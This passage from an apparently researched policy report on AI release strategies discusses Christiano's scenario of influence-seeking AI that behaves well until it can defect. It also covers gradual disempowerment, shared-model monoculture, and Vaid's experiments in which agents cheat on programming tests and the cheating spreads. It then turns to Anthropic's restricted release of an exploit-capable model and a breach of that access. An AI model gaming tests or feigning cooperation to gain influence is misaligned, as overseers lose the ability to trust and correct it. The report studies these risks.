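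All of this depends on the developer using its lead to improve safety, and outsiders can't check that if they don't know the lead exists. None of it requires secrecy from governments or auditors. A company can refuse to release a model and still report what the model can do, let independent testers examine it, and explain what its staff use it for. Public announcements might encourage rivals to race, which is a reason to keep some of these reports confidential. But a confidential report to the president's officials wouldn't protect against a president who planned to misuse the model, so legislators and independent auditors would need to see it too.

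In October, Toh (2026) at the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The compounding lead and the coup scenarios both support this, because neither requires a company to release anything. Also, if a company's duties begin only at release, it can postpone them by delaying release, and until then its own staff may be the only people who know what the model can do.

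## Harm that builds up slowly or through shared systems, 2019–2026

Most rules for AI releases are based on whether a particular model is dangerous. Such rules could miss some harms every time, because the harms build up over many releases that each look harmless, because thousands of organisations rely on the same model, or because AI systems learn bad behaviour from one another. Supporters of iterative deployment expect small steps to give people time to notice and correct problems, but this works only if people can see the problems and still have the power to fix them.

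### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano expected AI progress to be gradual, but in *What failure looks like*, an essay from March 2019, he described two catastrophes that could happen even if the world had several years to adjust. He thought faster progress would make both worse.

He called one of them "going out with a whimper". Machine learning improves a system by trial and error, so it works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can count reported crimes, for example, but it can't easily count the crimes it prevented. An AI told to bring down reported crime might prevent crimes, or it might discourage people from reporting them. At first, people would notice the trick and choose a better measure. Later, society would be too complicated for people to find fixes without AI, and that AI would be pursuing a measurable goal of its own. Investors might own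 increasingly valuable shares while their AI advisers merely persuaded them that they had influence.

Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

His other scenario, "going out with a bang", starts with training, which keeps whatever scores well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would score well as long as good behaviour was the best way to get it. Such systems could do useful work for years. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes some automated systems fail, and the disruption pushes others into conditions they weren't trained for. Once people can no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems have no reason to keep cooperating.

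Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce systems like this. He saw some hope because training changes a system gradually, so developers might get one that does roughly the right thing before any system is clever enough to gain by pretending.

Christiano's essay presents reasoning without measurements, but one of its points complicates the case for frequent releases. If developers get good at fixing small failures, he wrote, the world may never see a medium-sized one, and governments may not act without a clear warning. People would then mistake a long record of minor, quickly repaired faults for evidence that the systems are safe.

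### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk comes from one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Climate change is similar in that no single emission matters much.

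Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals control networks of hijacked household devices, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

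The scenario supports the idea that a weakened society copes worse with a shock. It is less convincing as an example of small harms adding up to a catastrophe, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but the world recovered from it, so it provides little evidence about permanent collapse. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh treats this as a reason to build better monitoring, which is fair advice but leaves the hypothesis hard to test. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which warning signs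 would show that a threshold was near.

Decisive and accumulative risks call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to address decisive risks. A body that only approved or rejected new models would miss accumulative risks. For these, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk.

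### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of control that could happen without a power-seeking AI or a final disaster. Their premise is that economies, governments and cultures have served people largely because they needed people to function. Duvenaud told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get, and that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed workers and soldiers.

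The argument then goes through these steps:

1. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in one role after another, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.
2. Companies that make the switch outcompete those that don't. Wages fall, and people have less say in how businesses run.
3. Governments rely less on workers for taxes and labour, so they have less reason to respond to them.
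4. AI produces more and more of what people read, watch and believe. In the past, an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out because those followers produced less. That limit disappears once people no longer do the producing.
5. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. People without economic power find it harder to influence the state, for example, and the state is what would have to restore their income.

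Harm can build up slowly even when each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. A tax office that replaces its clerks with a faster, more accurate AI system has done nothing wrong, and neither has the company that released the model. Testing the model would not reveal any dangerous capabilities.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. It argues that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies, land and chips. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to those owners. If AI systems were paid, competition from easily made copies might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. The result would be extreme inequality among people, with a small group still in charge.

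According to the critique, it is also unclear how the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could lose control if honest AI advisers were warning them about it, since they are few enough to reach an agreement and would have strong reasons to do so. The critique's guess is that a world in which AI is aligned (reliably does what people intend) and everyone still loses power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critique adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be an improvement, and that a slow problem leaves time to respond, with AI's help, once people understand it better.

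Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies to such objections. When he tells people that automation will weaken workers, they say the state will redistribute income. When he says the state will need its citizens less, they say democratic culture will restrain it, and when he says culture may drift too, they turn to the economy or the state again. Each answer is reasonable by itself but relies on an institution that is also coming to need people less. He also doubts that future AI will solve the problem. Powerful companies or governments will probably build it, and weaker AI will already have changed those institutions' goals by then.

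Kulveit's reply works well against the claim that owning capital will protect people, because ownership gives little protection unless a state enforces it. It is weaker against the argument about leaders. Supporters of the gradual disempowerment argument sometimes cite the British monarch, who has almost no say in what the tax office does, although it is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. But English kings knew they were losing power, and they lost most of it through civil war and revolution.

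More plausibly, then, most people would lose their influence while a few kept it. That would still be a disaster for most people, and unlike the coup scenarios described earlier, it would not require anyone to seize power deliberately. Kulveit says that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely, and that the argument matters most if no rapid loss of control happens first.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, which also applies to Kasirzadeh's scenario. Both accounts describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People organise, protest and change their minds about technologies, and historians have many examples of societies redirecting them, yet both accounts assume that people would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

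Opposition could slow the process, but Jedlička doesn't conclude that it would be peaceful. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social rupture before the technology arrives, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. So even a steady series of releases could have a sudden effect, because people respond to where they think the technology is heading.

No direct evidence settles the matter yet. Bengio and colleagues list labour market effects and risks to human autonomy as the two systemic risks of general-purpose AI, but no state has stopped needing its citizens' work. The first two steps are easy to believe, since companies replace labour whenever it pays. The third and fifth are much more speculative, because voters can act long before they become economically useless.

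### When everyone relies on the same model

Harm can also come from many organisations making the same mistake at once, which can happen when they all rely on one algorithm. Computer scientists call this widespread reliance a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

Suppose ten banks each use a model to judge the risk of their loans, and each model has a 5% chance of badly misjudging it in a given year. In both cases below, an average of 0.5 banks per year make this mistake.

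| | Chance that all ten banks make the mistake in the same year |
|---|---|
| Ten models with unrelated errors | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| One shared model | 5% |

If banks share a model, its failure could plausibly bring down the whole banking system, which is implausible if each bank uses its own. A regulator who examined the banks one by one would not see the difference. Lenders' methods of assessing credit had already converged before modern AI, and legal scholars have blamed this for failures in the financial crisis, when economic conditions changed and the methods went wrong together. Automated trading adds another danger because programs that react to one another's sales can turn a small fall in prices into a large one.

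Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even when conditions don't change and the shared model is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm can use either its own recruiters or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

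An invented example with three applicants shows how this can go wrong. Ana is worth 100 to either firm, Ben 10 and Cal nothing. A correct ranking puts them in that order, and a mistaken one puts Ana last, after Ben and Cal. The algorithm makes this mistake 10% of the time. Each firm's recruiters make it 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's. A firm can then expect to gain the following:

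| | The other firm uses the algorithm | The other firm uses recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the algorithm | 50 | 58.5 |
| It uses recruiters | 49.5 | 53 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 50. They would have got 53 if both had kept their recruiters. Both firms overlook Ana 10% of the time when they use the algorithm, but only 4% of the time with separate recruiters, because if one firm overlooks her, the other usually hires her.

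Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the same thing can happen at any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example, both firms would be better off sharing it if it overlooked Ana less than 4% of the time.

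How much this matters in practice is uncertain. The firms in the example lose about 6% of what they could have had, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models, though it leaves open whether the same is true in other models. Averages can also hide harm to individuals. If employers share an algorithm that underrates an applicant, they may all reject her, whereas a single recruiter's mistake would leave her free to apply elsewhere.

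Buying models from different companies should make shared errors less likely, but perhaps by less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Excluding correct answers keeps two accurate models from looking alike just because both are usually right. The models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so when the models shared a developer or underlying architecture. Errors were also more correlated among more accurate models, which suggests that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as they improve.

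Some of this agreement may arise because good models tend to choose a wrong answer that is nearly right, and the measure treats all wrong answers alike. The result still matters for anyone who uses one model to check another. If a model makes errors in 10% of loan decisions and an independent checker misses a tenth of them, errors get through in 1% of decisions. If the checker shares half of the first model's mistakes, errors get through in 5%.

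An organisation that rents a model can also lose access to it entirely, as happened with the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which a later section describes. No test of a model's accuracy would predict this kind of failure. A bank with its own copy of an open-weight model wouldn't face that risk, but it would share the model's errors with any competitors that had downloaded the same weights.

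### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers now run AI agents, models that can take actions such as writing and running software, in large teams that read and reuse one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, involving about 20,000 agents, that tested whether misbehaviour can spread through such teams. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

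Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to alter the tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer whenever it recognised the input. In the team experiments, a shared file showed agents what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it had passed the automatic check.

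Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

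Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file cheated too. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass.

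Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the file didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the file showed that the cheat had been accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

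The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). The difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

These networks are poor small-scale models of society. Every task was a programming problem that an agent couldn't complete honestly, so the temptation to cheat was much stronger than in most work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those experiments don't show how often one would arise in a real company. The agents also had no customers to complain that a program didn't work, and no managers who could lose their jobs over it.

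Not all models behave this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. According to Vaid, though, another team found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents in each network all ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show whether mixing models would slow the spread.

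The most useful comparison for release decisions is between 7% and 94%. A developer that tested this model one agent at a time would conclude that it rarely cheats. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during tests, and having automatic checks accept code only if it also passes hidden tests.

### Which risks grow with which pattern of release

These dangers don't all respond to release policy in the same way, and a change that reduces one can increase another.

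| Risk | Capability spreads to many holders | A few holders keep it for themselves | Many people use one company's hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose work and influence to AI | Rises, because nobody can slow the competition | The change may be slower, but the holders gain most of the power | Rises, and the supplier gains power as well |
| Small disruptions accumulate | More fraud, fake media and attacks | More inequality and surveillance | The supplier can block some misuse |
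| Organisations make the same error together | Falls only if the models make different mistakes | Limited to the holders' own systems | Rises |
| Users lose access together | Falls | Few outsiders depend on the model | Rises |
| Cheating spreads between agents | Rises if agents from different organisations share work | Could spread inside the developer | Rises if customers' agents share work |

The table is based more on the direction of the arguments than on measured effects, and the last row is an extrapolation from laboratory teams. The right-hand column describes how most people use the leading models today. This arrangement combines widespread use with concentrated control, so its particular risks are easy to miss when release is treated as a choice between open and closed. The supplier can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but a faulty update would reach them all just as quickly.

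Slower releases would help most with the harms in the first two rows, if someone uses the time to measure how far people's influence has declined and how well institutions are coping. They would do little about shared errors, because a model that every bank adopts over five years creates the same monoculture as one they all adopt in a week. Only models that fail in different ways would reduce shared errors, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests that the best models may be becoming more alike.

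## Claude Mythos and release to selected defenders, 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it wouldn't offer it to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access so they could repair important systems, under a programme it described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was trying to create an adaptation buffer, like the one Toner had described a year earlier, for a capability that already existed.

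### What Anthropic withheld

To break into a computer system through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Earlier AI models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, until then the company's best model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

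*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this second skill as one of the main reasons for the limited release. Anthropic hadn't trained the model to write exploits. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so rivals could expect to reach it just by continuing to improve their own models.

Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip-makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Many partners had already been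 using the model for several weeks, so selected access began before the public knew the model existed.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The new members came from industries such as power, healthcare and communications. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that the company didn't name them.

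### Fable 5, the same model behind a filter

Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to sell models this capable once it had adequate safeguards. On 22 May, it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards, in a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave only to selected users. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 has filters that check users' requests. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that questions about cybersecurity or biology go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filters also catch some requests about chemistry and some that look like distillation attempts, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

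*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, cites Anthropic's own figures. The older model takes over in under 5% of sessions, and testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats all the filters, though narrower tricks may still work. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days.

The design solves a problem that OpenAI had with GPT-2, whose smaller versions were worse at everything. Someone who uses Fable 5 for accounting gets the model's full capability. But a filter can't tell a hospital's security staff from a criminal when both ask the same question, so defenders who want unfiltered access have to apply to Anthropic and show who they are. The filters also became the main barrier between the public and Mythos-level hacking. A US government directive soon interrupted access to both models (see the next section).

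By the autumn, Anthropic's restricted models were no longer always more capable than those on general sale. On one cybersecurity benchmark reported on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while the generally available Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme with three levels of access, which covers both Opus 5.5 and the Mythos models. Selected defenders now get looser filters and, in some cases, a separate model.

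### What a head start needs

Defenders and attackers can use the same tool to find the same flaws. If defenders find a flaw first and fix it everywhere, attackers can't use it. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Carlini and colleagues point to older tools for finding flaws, which mainly helped defenders in the end. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models in the long run, but warn that attackers could benefit first if developers release the models carelessly.

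A head start is supposed to cover that dangerous period. In terms of the exposure formula from earlier, it succeeds if the repairs are finished before the buffer runs out. For that to happen:

- the organisations with access must be the ones whose software most needs repair;
- they must fix the flaws, and their users must install the fixes, in time;
- nobody else can get hold of the model;
- no rival can make a comparable model widely available first.

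### The leak on launch day

A small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's summary of a Bloomberg report of 21 April. The group met in a private online chat about unreleased AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was located. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

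Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the incident had affected its own systems. Tech Brew (2026) noted in its headline that the group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

The outsiders didn't have the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off, which made this leak much less serious than LLaMA's. But a criminal group with the same contacts could have spent two weeks looking for flaws before Bloomberg's report. The incident also shows why it is hard to meet all four conditions together. Expanding access from about 50 organisations to 200 protects more software, but it adds employees, contractors and suppliers who might let someone in.

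### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

In their first month with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical severity. Firms that could repair their own code often did so quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

Open-source software has been harder, because many of the people who maintain it are volunteers and the reports come from outside. Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source flaws that its models find:

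| Anthropic's totals for open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number without one tripled, because Anthropic was sending reports faster than maintainers were fixing them. The May figures for reports and patches appear in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), a message to a security mailing list. The November figures appear in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site.

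The best-known criticism uses a lower count. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks individual flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than two months earlier. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

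KIberblick explains that Anthropic's total of 629 includes patches by maintainers who never answered its report, whereas VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Both totals leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ended its review with an advertisement. Even by Anthropic's higher total, about seven out of eight reported flaws had no known patch.

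Much of the delay comes from checking. By October, Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Its new service sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, which gets warnings out sooner but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed assessment.

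AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably for difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without breaking something else. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and companies used the older Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. But the study suggests that a shortage of skilled engineers will still limit how quickly the worst flaws are fixed.

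A patch protects only those who install it. Poireault's magazine, Infosecurity, reported in October, citing the rating agency Moody's, that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. But only nine weeks passed between Glasswing's launch and Fable 5's release. Delay is also more dangerous than it used to be, because Mythos Preview can build attacks on flaws that have a patch many people haven't yet installed. Industrial systems, such as those that run power grids, are often the slowest to update. Anthropic's programme to bring Claude to the defenders of such systems through 11 firms began only in October, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026).

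### OpenAI's programme and the shrinking lead

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a level of hacking ability similar to that of Claude Mythos. OpenAI also set up a program for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, which applies different safeguards for approved users. In June it announced Project Daybreak, in which it works with partners to find and repair flaws. Each company runs its own admissions process, so a defender rejected by one can apply to the other, as can an attacker posing as a defender.

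Later models also scored similarly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on the benchmark where Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, but the comparison is rough because each company's models were tested on different tasks. A later section covers how far behind the open-weight models were.

Anthropic has acknowledged that its lead no longer keeps flaws secret for long. Security researchers traditionally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic says that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that it is already seeing more such cases. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) identified 18 flaws that someone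 had patched before Anthropic reported them.

If outsiders can find the same flaws, every week that a report waits for review shortens the defenders' head start. A shorter disclosure deadline encourages faster repairs but will also expose flaws in software whose maintainers can't keep up. Anthropic allows exceptions for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure.

### Who gets protected, and who profits

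Glasswing's first members included some of the richest technology companies in the world, which already had large security teams. Small software firms and rural hospitals had to wait. Anthropic argues that its partners' software runs on billions of people's devices, so repairing it protects many outsiders. That is a good reason to begin with companies like Microsoft and Apple, but those repairs don't help a hospital that never installs updates, or one whose weak point is an old program from a small supplier. The expansion in June, the wider programme in October and free scans for open-source projects all reduced this inequality, but only after the best-resourced defenders had had access to the model for months.

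Selective access can also give the chosen companies a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and JPMorganChase competes with banks that weren't launch partners. Anthropic gains too, because partners that build their defences around its model may keep paying once the free credits run out. Its later price for Mythos Preview was more than twice that of Fable 5. A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog relayed another writer's complaint that reporting flaws without patches looked like pressure to pay for protection.

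Anthropic now says that it includes a patch or a temporary remedy with its reports where possible. It also gave up sales by withholding the model from most customers, though only for nine weeks for uses unrelated to security or biology. Nothing in the public record shows that it chose partners for profit. But Anthropic, which sells the model, still decides who qualifies for full access, an arrangement that Shevlane wanted governments or independent bodies to supervise. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be best suited to run such work.

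### Was the danger exaggerated?

Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was mostly a marketing campaign. Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for withholding them, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It published digital fingerprints of some reports so that anyone can later confirm it had them at the time, but outsiders today can't tell from a fingerprint how serious a flaw is.

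Outside tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was a real advance. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI collected about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in writing exploits. AISI also found that in April the model couldn't reliably carry out attacks on well-defended networks by itself, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports.

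There is stronger evidence that the severity of the flaws was exaggerated. In April, Anthropic said that experts it hired had given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. By September, the ledger also included maintainers' ratings. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers know better how people use their software, so headline totals based on the model's ratings probably overstate the danger considerably.

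Other critics argued that smaller or older models could find some of the same flaws. Anthropic accepts part of this, writing in its May report that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them. In the Firefox test, Mythos was much better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws. If an ordinary model can find a flaw that only Mythos can exploit, withholding Mythos still makes an attack harder. But even without Mythos, defenders outside Glasswing could start looking for flaws, and attackers could find the easier ones. Withholding the model therefore gave defenders less extra time to deal with simple flaws than with complicated attacks.

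### What the statistics say about prevented harm

VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries (CVEs) in the standard public catalogue of security flaws in 2026 up to 9 November, compared with about 48,000 in the whole of 2025. In May, Anthropic reported that Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing for some time.

These figures measure discovery and repair. A 20-year-old flaw enters the catalogue only when someone reports it, so a higher count can mean that software is getting safer.

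The share of flaws that attackers exploit can also be misleading. If they exploit 1% of recorded flaws every year and the total rises from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000, but the share stays the same. The share also doesn't measure how much damage each flaw does. One flaw in a program that every hospital uses could do more damage than hundreds of others.

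VulnCheck credits Anthropic with discovering 442 of the year's catalogued flaws and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. The share may be low because early repair worked, because the flaws Anthropic found were less useful to attackers, or simply by chance, since the numbers are so small. Attackers may also exploit more of these flaws later.

None of these counts can show how many attacks Glasswing prevented, because an attack that didn't happen leaves no record. A better test would compare break-ins at organisations that had early access with those at similar organisations that didn't, and check whether the attackers used flaws that Mythos could have found. Anthropic hasn't named the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June, so outsiders can't yet make that comparison.

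## The US government takes a hand in access, June–December 2026

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI decided which defenders could use its models for security work. In the summer of 2026, the US government began to take part in these choices.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Donald Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both models from everyone |
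| 26 June | Approved organisations regain Mythos 5, and OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the remaining controls, and access returns the next day |
| 8 July | News breaks that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| 14 July | The White House launches Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| 4 August | Officials brief companies on a finished review framework but don't publish it |

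### What the order asks of developers

The administration's stated aims were to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on a classified test of the models' hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

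Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. LaCasse points out in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

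The order required officials to offer a review of models, but developers can decline it, and Section 3(c) rules out reading the provisions on models as authority for a mandatory licence. A separate provision required agencies to set up a clearinghouse to find flaws in software and coordinate repairs. Accounts of the order nevertheless differ on whether the review is compulsory. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a US foreign policy think tank, merges the two provisions by describing a mandate for a clearinghouse that screens models for up to 30 days.

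Reports also differ on when the review happens. Under the order, it happens before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, and the order doesn't set how long the period between partner access and public release should be. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, places the review later, before public release.

The timing of a government review affects how much defenders gain. Alder, the fictional company from earlier, planned to give water companies its hacking model three months before the public got it. The water companies still get three months if a 30-day review delays both releases, but only two if competition makes Alder keep its public date. They lose no time if the review runs while Alder is still doing its own tests, and they benefit if officials use the month to find flaws and pass them on.

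### Nineteen days without Fable 5

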